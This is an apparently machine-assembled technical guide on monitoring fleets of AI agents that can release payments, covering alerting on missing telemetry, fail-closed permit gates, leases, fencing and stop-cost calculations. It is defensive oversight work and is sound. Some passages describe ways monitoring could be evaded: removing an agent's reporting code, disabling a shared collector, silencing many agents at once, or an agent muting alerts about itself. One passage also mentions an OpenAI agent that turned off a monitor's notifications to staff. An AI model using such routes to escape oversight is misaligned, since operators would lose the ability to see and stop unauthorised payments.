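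People who replied to 林浩 recommended a separate alert for failed scrapes, and a rule that uses the average or maximum of the past ten minutes so that one missed scrape can't clear the alert. Brian Brazil agreed with the ten-minute rule and argued that changing what happens after an alert fires would achieve little. Brian Candler, another user, objected that a breach has to last several minutes before an alert fires, while a single evaluation can clear the alert. Brazil answered that the waiting period and the ten-minute average serve different purposes, and that rules on values that rise and fall need both.

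Prometheus later added an option called `keep_firing_for`, which keeps an alert active for a set time after the last breach. It arrived in version 2.42, which endoflife.date's *Prometheus* dates to January 2023. The option is still off by default. Without it, an alert deactivates at the first evaluation that doesn't meet the condition, according to Prometheus' *Alerting rules*.

With `keep_firing_for` set to ten minutes, agent 47's alert would last until 12:01. But the engineer would learn of real recoveries ten minutes late, and a second breach within those ten minutes would count as part of the first, so it would not trigger a new page.

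`keep_firing_for` only delays the false recovery, so the operator also needs a rule that detects the missing data. Prometheus records a series called `up` for each target it scrapes, with a value of 1 if the scrape succeeded and 0 if it failed. A rule that fires when `up` has been 0 for five minutes would fire for agent 47 at 11:57, four minutes before the first alert resolves. Without `keep_firing_for`, no alert would be active from 11:52 to 11:57, and the last message the engineer received would be "resolved".

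Candler (2024), in *Alertmanager frequently sending erroneous resolve notifications*, suggests turning off "resolved" messages. He argues that someone should investigate any problem serious enough for an alert before closing the case. This prevents misleading "resolved" messages, but somebody then has to close every case by hand.

### What current tools do when data disappears

Grafana, Elastic and Amazon CloudWatch all have settings for missing data. The table covers the case where a single rule tracks every agent in the fleet separately and agent 47's data disappears while its alert is firing. The defaults come from the tools' documentation as of late 2026.

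| Tool and setting | Only agent 47 disappears | All agents disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, no `keep_firing_for` (default) | Resolves at the next evaluation | All firing alerts resolve |
| Prometheus, `keep_firing_for` of 10 minutes | Resolves up to 10 minutes later | All firing alerts resolve up to 10 minutes later |
| Grafana, No Data (default) | Resolves after two evaluations | A separate "no data" alert fires |
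| Grafana, Alerting | Resolves after two evaluations | Every agent's alert fires |
| Grafana, Normal | Resolves after two evaluations | All alerts return to normal |
| Grafana, Keep Last State | Resolves after two evaluations | All alerts keep their state |
| Elastic, Do nothing (default) | Recovers | All active alerts recover |
| Elastic, Keep last known status | Stays active | All active alerts stay active |
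| Elastic, Recover immediately | Closes | All active alerts close |
| CloudWatch, missing (default) | Goes to OK | Alarm shows "insufficient data" |
| CloudWatch, ignore | Goes to OK | Alarm keeps its state |
| CloudWatch, breaching | Goes to OK | Alarm fires |
| CloudWatch, notBreaching | Goes to OK | Alarm goes to OK |

The Elastic rows assume its default recovery setting.

In Grafana, the four no-data settings apply only when the query returns nothing. Grafana's *Stale alert instances* explains that when one series disappears and others remain, the tool keeps the alert's state for two evaluations, then changes it to normal, sends a "resolved" message and removes the alert from the screen. Operators can raise the number of evaluations, which delays the false recovery. Grafana also has a separate setting for queries that fail, which by default raises an error alert.

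Grafana chose this behaviour because autoscaling constantly makes series appear and disappear, and alerting each time would create noise. Grafana attaches the reason "MissingSeries" to the message, and the operator can display it prominently so the engineer can see that agent 47 stopped reporting.

CloudWatch makes the same distinction. According to AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data*, a series that disappears from a query covering many series goes to OK whatever the setting, and any action linked to OK runs. A separate CloudWatch alarm for each agent does follow the setting. In AWS's example, an alarm needs three data points over the limit and looks back over the last five. If agent 47's last three data points were over the limit when it crashed, the alarm changes as follows:

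- After one or two missing data points, the alarm still has three real ones and keeps firing under every setting.
- At the third, "notBreaching" fills the gap with a good value and the alarm goes to OK.
- At the fifth, no real data points remain, and the default setting changes the alarm to "insufficient data".

Under "breaching" or "ignore", the alarm keeps firing throughout. None of these settings are available for alarms written in Prometheus' query language, because AWS's *treat_missing_data* doesn't apply to them.

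Elastic comes closest to distinguishing an agent that has recovered from one that has stopped sending data. Elastic's *No-data handling in Kibana Universal Alerting* describes a second query that can check whether an agent still has any data when its data stops matching the rule. If it does, the tool records a recovery, and otherwise it applies the operator's chosen no-data setting to that agent alone. The default setting, "Do nothing", skips this check, so the operator has to turn it on.

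"Keep last known status" prevents a false recovery for agent 47, but it can leave the alert open indefinitely. If the agent's replacement has a new identity, agent 47's data never resumes, so somebody has to close the alert, using the leave record as evidence that the agent has gone.

### Why a rule for the whole fleet misses one agent

Prometheus' *Query functions* describes `absent`, a function for detecting missing data that returns 1 if no series matches the query and nothing otherwise. An alert rule that uses it on the fleet's failure rates will fire if all 200 agents disappear. If only agent 47 disappears, 199 series still match and the rule doesn't fire.

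The operator could write one such rule for each agent, but would have to add and delete rules as the fleet changes. Robust Perception's *Alerting on numbers being too big or small is easy with Prometheus* explains that there is no general version of the rule because Prometheus can't determine which series should exist.

Grafana suggests a query that finds every series present at some point in the past 24 hours but absent for the past ten minutes. This finds agent 47 without the rule having to name it. It can't find an agent that never connected, and it reports finished agents as missing. It also causes a false recovery, because after 24 hours of silence agent 47 drops out of the results and its alert resolves.

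An inventory avoids these problems. Suppose the inventory publishes a series called `expected_agent` for each agent that should be running, and the operator configures Prometheus to attach the agent's name to its `up` series. The following query then lists every expected agent without a successful scrape:

`expected_agent unless on (agent) (up == 1)`

The query returns any agent that never connected, but not a finished agent whose leave record has removed it from the expected list. If the inventory stops publishing, the query has no agents to list and returns nothing. The check would then pass without examining any agents, so the operator also needs an `absent` rule for `expected_agent`.

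The query works only if Prometheus scrapes each agent directly. If it scrapes a collector that gathers telemetry from many agents, `up` shows only that the collector is reachable. The operator then has to compare the inventory with the agents' own heartbeats.

### Choosing what missing data should do

The right setting depends on what an agent's silence is likely to mean and on how much harm a wrong guess could cause.

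Grafana's *No-data and error handling* recommends **holding the last state** when gaps are brief and fix themselves, such as a missed scrape, so that an alert doesn't resolve and fire again each time. But if agent 48 was normal when it went silent, it also stays normal on the screen. Grafana's *State and health of alerts*, written for an older version, therefore advises against relying on this setting alone where strict monitoring matters. The operator should pair it with a rule that fires when an agent has been silent for a few minutes.

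**Alert rules should use a separate no-data state for broken collection.** The operator can then send the problem to the people who maintain the collectors instead of the owner of the invoice agents. The no-data state must also notify somebody. One customer of Gruntwork, which sells ready-made cloud configurations, had an outage that triggered no alarms, and then found that the supplied alarms used CloudWatch's default setting for missing data. In Coralogix, another monitoring product, the no-data state appears on screen but doesn't trigger a notification, according to its documentation page *No data state*.

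**An agent with dangerous permissions should trigger an alarm when it goes silent.** AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation* recommends treating missing data as a breach for heartbeats, where missing data indicates a problem. The operator should apply this setting to a heartbeat rule, not the failure-rate rule. Otherwise, when agent 47 loses its connection, the engineer gets an alert about a high failure rate and starts by looking for failed tasks. The verdict on the agent's payments stays "unknown" even after the alarm fires.

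**An empty result should pass only when events are rare and a heartbeat shows that collection works.** Suppose the payment tool sends a record only when it refuses an unapproved payment. On a normal day there are no records, so an alert for missing records would fire constantly. The operator can treat an empty result as a pass if the tool's heartbeats arrive through the same collector and their event numbers show that no record is missing. Without those heartbeats, a broken collector would also produce a pass.

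A default setting can also be wrong for events like these. AWS recommends "notBreaching" for a count of rejected requests in its DynamoDB database, because the count produces data only when an error occurs. But alarms on DynamoDB metrics default to "ignore". After the errors stop, no new data arrives to clear the alarm, so it can keep firing until somebody changes the setting.

An operator can also hide missing data by accident. For cases where missing data isn't a problem, Grafana suggests rewriting the query to return zero when it finds nothing. A count of refused payments then shows zero both when no payments were refused and when no records were received. If the payment tool reports the zero itself, the operator can tell the two apart, because a broken connection also stops the zeros.

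Coralogix makes this substitution automatically for log alerts that don't group results by a field such as the agent's name. It treats an empty result as a count of zero, so the no-data setting has no effect. The editor still offers the setting without a warning, so an operator could choose "alert on missing data" and believe that the rule covers silent agents.

### One failed collector and 196 silent agents

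Four of the 200 agents have finished. Suppose the other 196 are healthy and send their telemetry through one collector. If that collector fails, a rule that checks each agent separately raises 196 alerts within minutes. The engineer has only one problem to fix, but could easily miss an unrelated alert among the 196.

In Grafana, the "Alerting" no-data setting makes every agent's alert fire when the whole query returns nothing, while the default setting raises a separate alert about the missing data. Neither setting applies if even one agent reports without going through the collector, because the query still returns something. The operator should therefore write a separate alert rule for the collector.

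Most tools can also combine notifications. Prometheus uses a companion program, Alertmanager, to summarise alerts, limit how often they are sent and handle dependencies between them. MetricFire's *Top 5 Prometheus Alertmanager Gotchas* describes how the operator chooses which labels to group by. Grouping by collector produces one message that lists 196 agents and keeps them separate from agents that fell silent for other reasons, whereas grouping by agent name would still produce 196 messages.

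The alert has to get the collector's name from the inventory, because the silent agents' own series have disappeared. The inventory query above keeps the labels on `expected_agent`, so each alert can include the agent's collector, owner and permissions.

A dependency reduces the noise further by muting the agents' silence alerts while the collector's alert is active. It should block only the messages, so the fleet's screen still shows 196 agents as unknown. Any agent that stays silent after the collector recovers should trigger its own alert. If 195 agents resume and agent 47 doesn't, agent 47 has another problem, and somebody may have switched off its reporting during the outage.

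Some shared failures have no rule of their own. For example, if a faulty network switch cuts off 60 agents, the collector still looks healthy. The operator can cover such cases with one alert that fires when more than, say, 10% of a site's agents are silent.

### Grace periods

A grace period is a delay between detecting silence and alerting somebody, which gives an agent time to restart or reconnect. Prometheus's example rule for an unreachable target waits five minutes, and Robust Perception's example rule for a missing group of targets waits ten.

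The grace period starts when the heartbeat timeout ends, so the two delays add up. With a timeout of 90 seconds and a grace period of five minutes, an invoice agent could release payments unobserved for about six and a half minutes before the alert fires. A single grace period therefore doesn't suit the whole fleet, because agents that can release payments need a shorter one than agents that can't.

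An agent can also fail repeatedly without exceeding the grace period. Suppose agent 47 keeps crashing, each time staying down for four minutes and then running for one. A rule that requires five continuous minutes of silence never fires, even though the agent is down 80% of the time. A second rule can fire if the agent was reachable for less than 90% of the past hour.

A new agent has no last report from which to measure silence, so the operator can start timing when the agent enters the inventory and alert if no first heartbeat arrives within a few minutes.

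### Maintenance windows that expire

Grafana recommends muting alerts during planned maintenance and rollouts. Each mute should list the agents it covers and have an end time. Suppose the operator upgrades 20 invoice agents from 14:00 to 14:30 and mutes their missing-data alerts for that half hour. If agent 112 hasn't returned by 14:30, its alert should go out then, without another grace period. If the mute had no end time, agent 112's absence would stay hidden until somebody remembered to remove the mute.

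The monitor should continue to record verdicts during the window, since the upgraded agents may still hold their credentials while they are silent.

Operators also need to check which alerts a mute covers. Grafana's separate no-data alert doesn't carry all the labels of the original alert, so a mute based on those labels may not apply to it. The 20 upgraded agents could then trigger an alert the operator thought was muted. If the operator adds a broad mute to stop that alert, that mute could hide a real collector failure.

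Agents should not be able to create or extend mutes. An agent with that power could silence alerts about itself, much as the OpenAI agent mentioned earlier turned off a monitor's notifications to staff.

### Severity by permission and length of silence

A silent agent that can only read invoices probably needs a restart, while one that can release payments could be spending money. Suppose the operator divides the fleet so that only some agents can release payments. The severity of a silence alert could then follow this scale:

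| What the agent can do | First 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Log entry | Log entry | Ticket for the owner |
| Prepare payments for a person to release | Log entry | Ticket for the owner | Page the on-call engineer |
| Release payments | Page the on-call engineer | Page the owner as well | Page the security team as well |

The times here are examples. The longer an agent is silent, the less likely it is that a short network fault is the cause, and the more time the agent has had to act unobserved if it is still running. Paging someone immediately is practical only if false suspicions are rare. With the earlier limit of three missed heartbeats, and assuming heartbeats are lost independently, 200 agents that make payments would cause a false page every day or two.

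In Prometheus, the operator can build this scale from several copies of the silence rule, each with its own waiting time and severity label. When a collector fails and one alert covers all the agents behind it, that alert should take the highest severity among them. Otherwise, somebody could hide the silence of an agent that makes payments by disabling the collector it shares with harmless agents.

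Automatically generated rules may set the severity too low. *Absent Metrics Operator*, a tool for Prometheus, finds every measurement that an alert rule uses and creates a second rule that fires if the measurement is missing for ten minutes. This saves staff from writing hundreds of rules by hand. But in the tool's example, the original alert is "critical" and the alert about its missing data is only "info". If that measurement were the count of unapproved payments, staff would lose a critical alert and get a notice they might not read until the next day.

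A silence alert's severity shouldn't fall just because time has passed. It should close when the agent's heartbeats resume and its missing events arrive, or when a leave record accounts for all its events and shows that its credentials no longer work. If heartbeats resume but the events from the gap never arrive, the operator can lower the alert from a page to a ticket, but the payments made during the gap still need checking against the bank's records.

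## Deciding what an agent may do while it is unobserved

Three of the ten silent invoice agents can still release payments, and an alert takes minutes to reach someone who can find out which three. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what an agent may do while it is silent.

### Fail-open and fail-closed

A system fails open if it lets agents continue when the monitor or its evidence is unavailable, and fails closed if it blocks or stops them. For example, if a payment tool cannot reach the service that records approvals, it releases the payment anyway if it fails open and holds it if it fails closed.

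The classic argument for failing closed comes from a 1975 paper on computer security by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. Under their principle of "fail-safe defaults", nobody has access unless the system finds a reason to grant it. Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the page that lists this and their other design principles.

Saltzer and Schroeder argue that mistakes are easier to notice in rules that grant permission than in rules that exclude people. A faulty permission rule tends to refuse somebody who should have access, and that person complains, while a faulty exclusion rule tends to admit somebody it should have kept out, and nobody notices in normal use. If the invoice operator keeps a list of agents that may pay and agent 47 is left off by mistake, unpaid suppliers will soon call. If the operator instead keeps a list of agents that may not pay and agent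 47 is left off by mistake, the agent can go on paying and nothing looks wrong.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle is to refuse access when no rule grants it. Applying it when the component that checks the rules has crashed needs further justification, because they assume that refusing is safe. It usually is safe to refuse a payment, but it may not be safe to refuse the next command to a robot arm that is holding a heavy load.

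### A monitor that is down and an agent that is silent

If the monitor goes down while 200 agents are working, the operator has no particular reason to suspect any of them, and stopping them would halt all the fleet's work. The agents may be storing complete records on their own machines. The monitor can't send a stop command while it is down, so any restriction has to take effect without it.

If agent 47 goes silent while the monitor is working, the operator has a reason to check it, and stopping it affects only its own suppliers. The monitor can act directly, for example by telling the payment tool to reject the agent's requests.

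Using the same rule for a monitor outage and a single silent agent works badly. If unobserved agents must always stop, restarting the monitor halts 200 agents, but if they may always continue, an agent can still make payments after somebody removes its reporting code. The operator could instead let agents continue for 15 minutes when the monitor is down, but withdraw a single agent's permission to make payments after 90 seconds of silence.

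The payment tool then has to distinguish the two cases, since in both it stops receiving confirmation that agent 47 is in good standing. The monitor can help by sending the tool its own heartbeats. If the heartbeats arrive but agent 47's confirmation doesn't, the problem is with agent 47. If the heartbeats stop, the 15-minute rule applies. Anyone who can block the heartbeats can get those 15 minutes for any agent, so the period should be short, and payments should stop when it ends.

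### Gates that require a permit

A permit gate sits between the agent and a tool. The agent proposes an action, the gate checks it, and the tool carries it out only if the gate has issued a permit. An error or a timeout produces no permit, so the action doesn't happen. If a monitor instead sends a "stop" message when it detects a problem, losing that message lets the action through.

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, writes the rule as:

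Exec(A) ⟺ B(A, P, S) = PERMIT

The gate, B, checks a proposed action A, in a standard form, against the policy P and the current system state S. It returns PERMIT, DEFER or DENY, where DEFER means the action waits for approval. The tool executes A only if the result is PERMIT. If the gate fails, times out or lacks information it needs, the result is treated as DENY or DEFER.

Each permit is signed, expires, and applies to one exact action under one version of the policy. An agent with a permit to pay $300 can't use it to pay $30,000. The state S can also include the condition of the agent's telemetry. For example, the invoice gate could refuse a payment unless the monitor has a complete record from that agent up to some point in the last 90 seconds.

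A gate controls only the routes that pass through it. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a gate, built into the core of an experimental operating system, that checks the tool calls agents make through the Model Context Protocol. Son claimed in an earlier version of the paper that the gate covered all 123 routes from agents to the system, but withdrew the claim after a new count found 59 routes, of which the gate covers 43. Ten of the others need no check, but the remaining six let agents reach stored data or send and receive messages without one. An invoice agent would have an unchecked route if it could log in to the bank's website as well as use the payment tool.

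### What four designs have tested

*Faramesh* and *Governed MCP* both deny by default. *Governed MCP* uses a language model to judge whether a tool call is dangerous. If that model is unavailable, its gate denies every tool call on the system until the model recovers.

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a system that fails closed at two levels. A separate process, the kernel, authorises the agent's actions. If the kernel is unreachable or its answer has an invalid signature, the system denies the request. The agent also doesn't start if it can't reach the kernel, and it halts its consequential actions if it loses contact for too long while running, so disabling the kernel also disables the agent.

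Dobrin and Chmiel also proved part of this by machine. They gave Z3, an automated theorem prover, a simplified model of the gate and had it prove that in every possible state:

(gate passes ∧ fail-closed setting) ⟹ (kernel allowed it ∧ no transport error)

An implication is also true if its left side can never hold, just as "every agent complied" is true when there are no agents. To guard against this, Dobrin and Chmiel used Z3 to confirm that the model can reach a fail-open setting. This shows that the model includes the alternative to failing closed, but it doesn't by itself show that the left side can hold. Showing that would require a state where the gate passes a request under the fail-closed setting. Dobrin and Chmiel also report non-vacuity proofs for individual gates.

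A second tool, Kani, checked one part of the shipped code, the decision function of a circuit breaker. A circuit breaker stops calling a service after repeated failures. It blocks calls when it is "open" and lets them through when it is "closed". The function has three breaker states and two yes-or-no inputs, which makes 12 combinations. Kani proved that an open breaker blocks every call until its waiting period ends, and that a breaker testing whether the service has recovered allows one trial call at a time.

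The proof covers the decision but not the accuracy of its inputs. Dobrin and Chmiel list as an open question whether an agent could overload the kernel and leave the breaker with outdated information showing that the kernel is reachable.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate for robots controlled by a language model. The gate rejects ordinary actions if a signature is invalid, the robot's state is out of date or the checking program fails. A few emergency actions remain available: stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions for each.

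Those conditions need to be specified carefully. In an early trial, the gate accepted an order to return to base because the policy omitted the requirement that the battery be low. After Chepuri and Srivastava added it, the gate rejected the same order.

| Design | Behaviour when the gate cannot decide | What the author or authors tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faramesh | Denies or defers | 200 of 200 timeout and kill-switch trials, on one computer | Whether tools outside the test setup obey the gate |
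| Governed MCP | Denies all tool calls | Denial when the model is unavailable, inside the experimental system | Planned checks on the six open routes |
| Unfireable Safety Kernel | Denies the request, and halts the agent if the outage lasts | Proofs of the decision rule; six tests of errors, timeouts and forged replies | Behaviour at full load; attacks by outside testers |
| AuthGuard-R | Rejects all but emergency actions | Rejection of 109 of 109 unauthorised actions that language models proposed | The emergency actions; a full robot control loop |

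In every case, the people who built the system also tested it. Governed MCP is only partly fail-closed. It blocks calls when its model is missing, but if the model's confidence that a call is dangerous is between 70% and 90%, it allows the call and logs a warning. On Son's own benchmark, 7 of 37 dangerous calls got through.

When the model is unavailable, Son's published algorithm also returns a denial without writing an audit entry, although Son writes that every decision gets one. An operator who copied the algorithm would have no record of the denials during an outage.

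Fatmi reports that Faramesh's coverage in normal operation was 0.9993, where coverage is one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid permit. If that definition is taken literally, about 7 in every 10,000 attempts executed without one. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to injected faults and malformed requests, but the shortfall is hard to reconcile with another set of results in which every listed attempt to bypass the gate failed. Faramesh also has a "shadow mode" that records decisions without enforcing them, so a fleet left in that mode by mistake would in effect fail open.

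### Leases that lapse when heartbeats stop

Unlike a permit, which covers one action, a lease gives permission for a period and expires unless somebody renews it. The monitor can renew agent 47's lease to release payments whenever it receives a heartbeat and has every event up to the number in that heartbeat. When the heartbeats stop, the lease runs out without anyone having to detect the silence or send a command.

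With a heartbeat every 30 seconds and a 90-second lease, an agent whose last heartbeat left at 11:58:40 can no longer make payments after 12:00:10. The silence alert described earlier could take six and a half minutes to reach a person. But the lease would not have prevented agent 47's duplicate payment at 11:59 in the earlier example, because the lease still had 70 seconds left. A shorter lease reduces this exposure but lapses by mistake more often.

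Letting a healthy agent's lease lapse by mistake does less harm than shutting the agent down. The lapse lasts about 30 seconds, until the next heartbeat, and delays a payment or two, whereas killing the agent loses its work in progress. An operator can therefore quickly withdraw an agent's permission to make payments but wait much longer before killing it.

The lease must have expired on both the first agent's timer and the monitor's before another agent takes over the work. The first agent counts the 90 seconds from when it sent the heartbeat, and the monitor counts from when it sent the renewal, which is slightly later. The agent's timer therefore ends first, even if the two clocks show different times, as long as they run at nearly the same speed. A 1% difference in speed amounts to 0.9 seconds over the lease, so the monitor can wait a few extra seconds to be safe.

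The payment tool should check the lease itself. Suppose agent 47 checks its lease at 12:00:05, finds five seconds left, and then freezes for a minute because its machine is overloaded. When it resumes, it releases the payment even though the lease has expired. Somebody who altered an agent's code to remove its reporting could also have removed its lease check.

A long-lived credential can let an agent keep acting after its lease expires. Saltzer and Schroeder advised being sceptical of systems that reuse the result of an earlier permission check, because the permission may have changed since. If the bank accepts a login token for an hour without checking with the operator again, an agent that obtained one at 11:58 can make payments until 12:58, even if its lease expires sooner. The token should expire no later than the lease.

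When a silent agent reconnects, the monitor should renew the agent's lease only after the missing events have arrived or someone has checked the gap against the bank's records.

### Fencing a missing agent before replacing it

A missing agent may still be running. The monitor can mark it as missing, and the scheduler can delete its record, but neither step stops the process. A stop command may never arrive, because it often depends on the same connection that failed. The documentation for Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, warns that programs marked for deletion may continue to run on a machine that has lost contact with the control system.

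If the scheduler starts a replacement while the original is still running, both agents will work on the same suppliers and may pay the same invoices. Fencing prevents this by blocking the original before the replacement starts. The inventory already numbers each start of agent 47, so the operator can use those numbers:

1. The scheduler tells the payment tool to reject requests from any start of agent 47 before the fourth.
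2. The payment tool confirms the change.
3. The scheduler launches the fourth start.
4. The fourth start checks the bank's records for payments that the third start made.

The order matters because both agents could pay if the fourth agent started before the tool confirmed. Without confirmation, the replacement can read invoices and prepare payments but must not release any.

Every tool the agent can use needs such a fence. If an old accounting system cannot check start numbers, the operator can revoke the agent's password or shut down its machine. Disconnecting the machine from the network also blocks payments, but the agent can still change files on its own disk.

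The operator can fence an agent without knowing whether it is running. Seven of the ten silent invoice agents have already stopped, so they are unaffected when the payment tool rejects their old start numbers.

### Actions already under way

Leases and fences block new actions but don't recall those an agent has already sent. When agent 47 goes silent during a payment, its replacement can't tell whether agent 47 has not yet sent the payment, has sent it and is waiting for the bank, or has completed it without reporting it.

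The safest way to retry is to give each payment a permanent identifier, such as the invoice number. If the bank receives the same identifier twice, it returns the first result instead of paying again. Fatmi tested a similar check by having 64 workers submit a million copies of one action, and none caused a second execution. The test ran on one machine. The check also treats identical requests as duplicates, so two genuine payments of $300 to the same supplier would need different invoice numbers.

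Some tasks are more dangerous half-finished than finished. If an agent moves money between two company accounts and stops after the withdrawal, the money is in neither account. The operator should decide in advance whether an interrupted task should be completed, undone or frozen for a person to examine. Before starting a task, an agent should also renew its lease if it is about to expire. If a transfer can take 20 seconds, an agent with 10 seconds left on its lease shouldn't begin the transfer without renewing.

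*Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for undoing software updates to robots. A crash during an update can leave the new version running while the log shows that the update never finished. Before each update, the system saves a way to reverse it and sets a deadline for the update to finish. If anything fails, the system reverses the update first and then writes the final log entry. The entry reads "rolled back" if the reversal worked and "failed" if it didn't and a person has to intervene.

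Qin and colleagues injected faults at 12 points in the process. The log matched the running version in all 600 trials of their procedure, compared with 200 of 600 trials of a fail-open variant that left the partial update running. Their guarantees don't cover a crash of the host process during a reversal. Payments are also harder to reverse than software updates, because a supplier may already have spent the money. The invoice operator could schedule payments for the evening, which would leave several hours to cancel them.

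### The case for failing open

Failing closed protects against what an unobserved agent might do, but it also stops useful work. Qin and colleagues reject fail-open for robots but consider it well justified for web services, where an outage is usually worse than running a partly updated system. An agent that answers routine questions from a public price list is closer to a web service than to a robot. If its monitor fails for ten minutes, stopping the agent would leave customers' questions unanswered and prevent very little harm.

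A fail-closed gate can also cause an outage when it is working but slow. Governed MCP takes about 0.36 seconds to classify a call and handles one at a time, which limits it to about 2.8 calls per second. If 200 invoice agents shared that capacity equally, each could make one call every 71 seconds. If they called tools more often, a queue would build up, and a rule that treats timeouts as denials would block harmless work. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that an attacker who overloads their kernel can also cause an outage, even though no unauthorised action gets through.

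In physical systems, an abrupt stop can itself do harm. A delivery robot that halts on a road is an obstacle, and an arm that loses power may drop its load. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dropped object or a collision requires recovery, whereas a blocked message in a software system leaves no physical trace.

They also simulated actions that became unsafe after approval because conditions changed. All of these actions continued without monitoring during execution, compared with 22.2% with monitoring and recovery. The other methods they compared checked actions only beforehand and detected none of these changes. A robot that loses its monitor therefore needs to be able to reach a safe state on its own, for example by lowering its load and then stopping.

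Control services can also cause large outages. On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud and many services that depend on it failed for several hours. According to Google's incident report, the fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request is authorised and within its quota. Google had added a quota check in May without proper error handling. A policy change with blank fields then spread around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly wherever it read them, so requests that needed its approval failed.

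Google's engineers identified the cause within about ten minutes and deployed a fix within 40. In some large regions, recovery took almost three hours because many copies of the program restarted at once and overloaded the database they relied on. Google promised to isolate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that the program could still serve requests when one check failed.

Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. By its own account, a change to database permissions added duplicate entries to a file that its bot detector used. The file exceeded a limit of 200 entries, and the software that read it crashed. Websites behind Cloudflare returned errors for about three hours. An older version of the software kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of 0, which means no score was computed. Computed scores run from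 1, for traffic that is almost certainly automated, to 99. Customers who blocked every score below a threshold therefore turned away real visitors. Their rules treated a missing score as a low one, much as a simple monitor treats an empty log as a pass.

Neither company was running AI agents in these incidents, and neither incident shows that authorisation should fail open. A quota check that fails open may let a customer use more than it has paid for, whereas an authorisation check that fails open may let a stranger read the customer's data. The operator should set the default for each check separately. In the invoice fleet, the check on how many documents an agent reads per hour can fail open while the payment approval check fails closed.

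### Working out when to stop an agent

For a single agent, the operator can compare the expected cost of each choice. Let p be the probability that the agent causes harm during the silence if it continues, H the cost of that harm and C the cost of stopping the agent. The operator should stop it if:

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C/H

Suppose stopping an invoice agent costs $50 in delay and staff time, and a wrong payment costs $20,000. The operator should stop the agent if the chance that it will make a wrong payment is greater than 50/20,000, or 0.25%.

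The probability of a wrong payment depends on how long the silence lasts. If a running agent has a 0.01% chance of making one in each minute, the probability reaches the threshold after about 25 minutes. An operator who expects a longer silence should stop the agent immediately, because waiting 25 minutes would only add risk.

The probability of harm, p, also depends on whether the agent is still running. If q is the probability that it is running and r is the probability that a running agent causes harm, then p = q × r. Three of the ten silent invoice agents are running, so q is 30%. If the $50 is staff time that the operator spends in every case, the rule becomes 0.3 × r × $20,000 > $50, and the threshold for r is about 0.83%. If the $50 is instead the value of interrupted work, stopping a crashed agent interrupts no work, so the expected cost of stopping is q × $50. Then q cancels from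 both sides, the threshold for r returns to 0.25%, and the operator doesn't need to know whether the agent is running.

The stop command may also not reach the agent. If it has a 50% chance of getting through, it prevents only half of the expected harm, and the threshold doubles to 0.5%. Revoking the agent's payment access at the tool is more reliable because it doesn't require contact with the agent.

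In practice, r is the hardest number to obtain. By the rule of three, an operator needs about 1,200 independent observations without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.25%. The 190 clean reports at noon can show only that the rate is below 1.6%, and only for the agents that were reporting. A threshold this low is a reason to withdraw a silent agent's payment power unless the operator has better evidence about why it is silent.

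The calculation suits losses the company can absorb. It treats a certain loss of $50 the same as a 0.25% chance of losing $20,000, which is reasonable for a decision that recurs often but less so if an agent could empty the company's account. A spending cap at the bank limits H. Without one, the operator has no upper limit for H to use in the formula.

### When one fault silences the whole fleet

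When the collector fails and 196 healthy agents go silent, applying the rule to each agent separately underestimates the cost of stopping them all. At $50 per agent, the total would be $9,800. But stopping all of them halts the company's payments, and late fees and manual work might bring the cost to $60,000. The threshold would then be 60,000/(196 × 20,000), or about 1.5% per agent, six times the threshold for stopping one agent.

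The probability of harm changes as well. A failed collector explains the silence without any agent having misbehaved, which makes harm less likely. But a faulty software update could both disable reporting and cause every agent to make a wrong payment, so the losses would occur together. A 0.25% chance of losing $3.92 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $9,800, but a company that can easily absorb a $9,800 loss might not survive losing $3.92 million.

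Kubernetes removes work more slowly when many machines stop responding. By default, it removes work from one unresponsive machine every ten seconds in each zone (a group of machines in the same location). If at least 55% of a zone's machines are unresponsive, it slows to one every 100 seconds, or stops removing work there if the cluster has 50 machines or fewer. If every machine in the cluster is unresponsive, it treats the cause as a lost connection to the control system and removes nothing.

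Suppose a single zone has 200 machines, each running one invoice agent, and 120 of them go silent. Kubernetes would take 20 minutes to clear them all at the normal rate and 3 hours and 20 minutes at the reduced rate. The reduced rate gives staff time to discover a network fault.

Eureka, a registry that Netflix built to track its running services, uses a similar limit. Each service instance normally renews its registration every 30 seconds, and Eureka removes an instance that hasn't renewed for 90 seconds. If total renewals fall below 85% of the expected number, Eureka stops removing instances. A fleet of 200 agents would send 400 renewals a minute, so Eureka would stop removing agents when about 30 of them went silent.

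These limits suit systems in which the main danger is removing healthy machines. In an agent fleet, leaving a silent agent in place is also dangerous because it may keep its permissions. Someone who wanted agent 47 to keep running unobserved could silence 30 agents at once and trigger the protection for all of them.

The operator can avoid this by applying the limit only to killing and replacing agents, while still letting payment leases expire. When the collector fails, 196 agents can no longer release payments after 90 seconds, but they keep running and preparing payments for later release. They don't need to be restarted, and they keep their stored events. The operator can also limit automatic shutdowns to, say, five agents every ten minutes, and require a person to approve more.

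The service that issues leases can fail in the same way as the collector, which would block payments across the whole fleet. A second lease service on separate machines reduces that risk. If all 196 agents sent their stored events and requested new leases at the same moment after an outage, they could overload the monitor, much as the restarting programs did at Google. To limit the load, each agent can wait a random time before reconnecting and wait longer after each failed attempt.

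### Defaults by action and length of silence

The table gives starting points for one silent agent with a 90-second lease. If the monitor itself is down, the period in the first column could last 15 minutes instead. Reading counts as low-risk only if the agent can't send the data elsewhere, because nobody can undo a leak.

| What the agent wants to do | First 90 seconds | 90 seconds to 30 minutes | After 30 minutes |
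|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Allow | Allow | Finish the current task, then block |
| Draft payments or make other changes that staff can undo | Allow | Allow, and save a way to reverse each change | Block until the missing events arrive |
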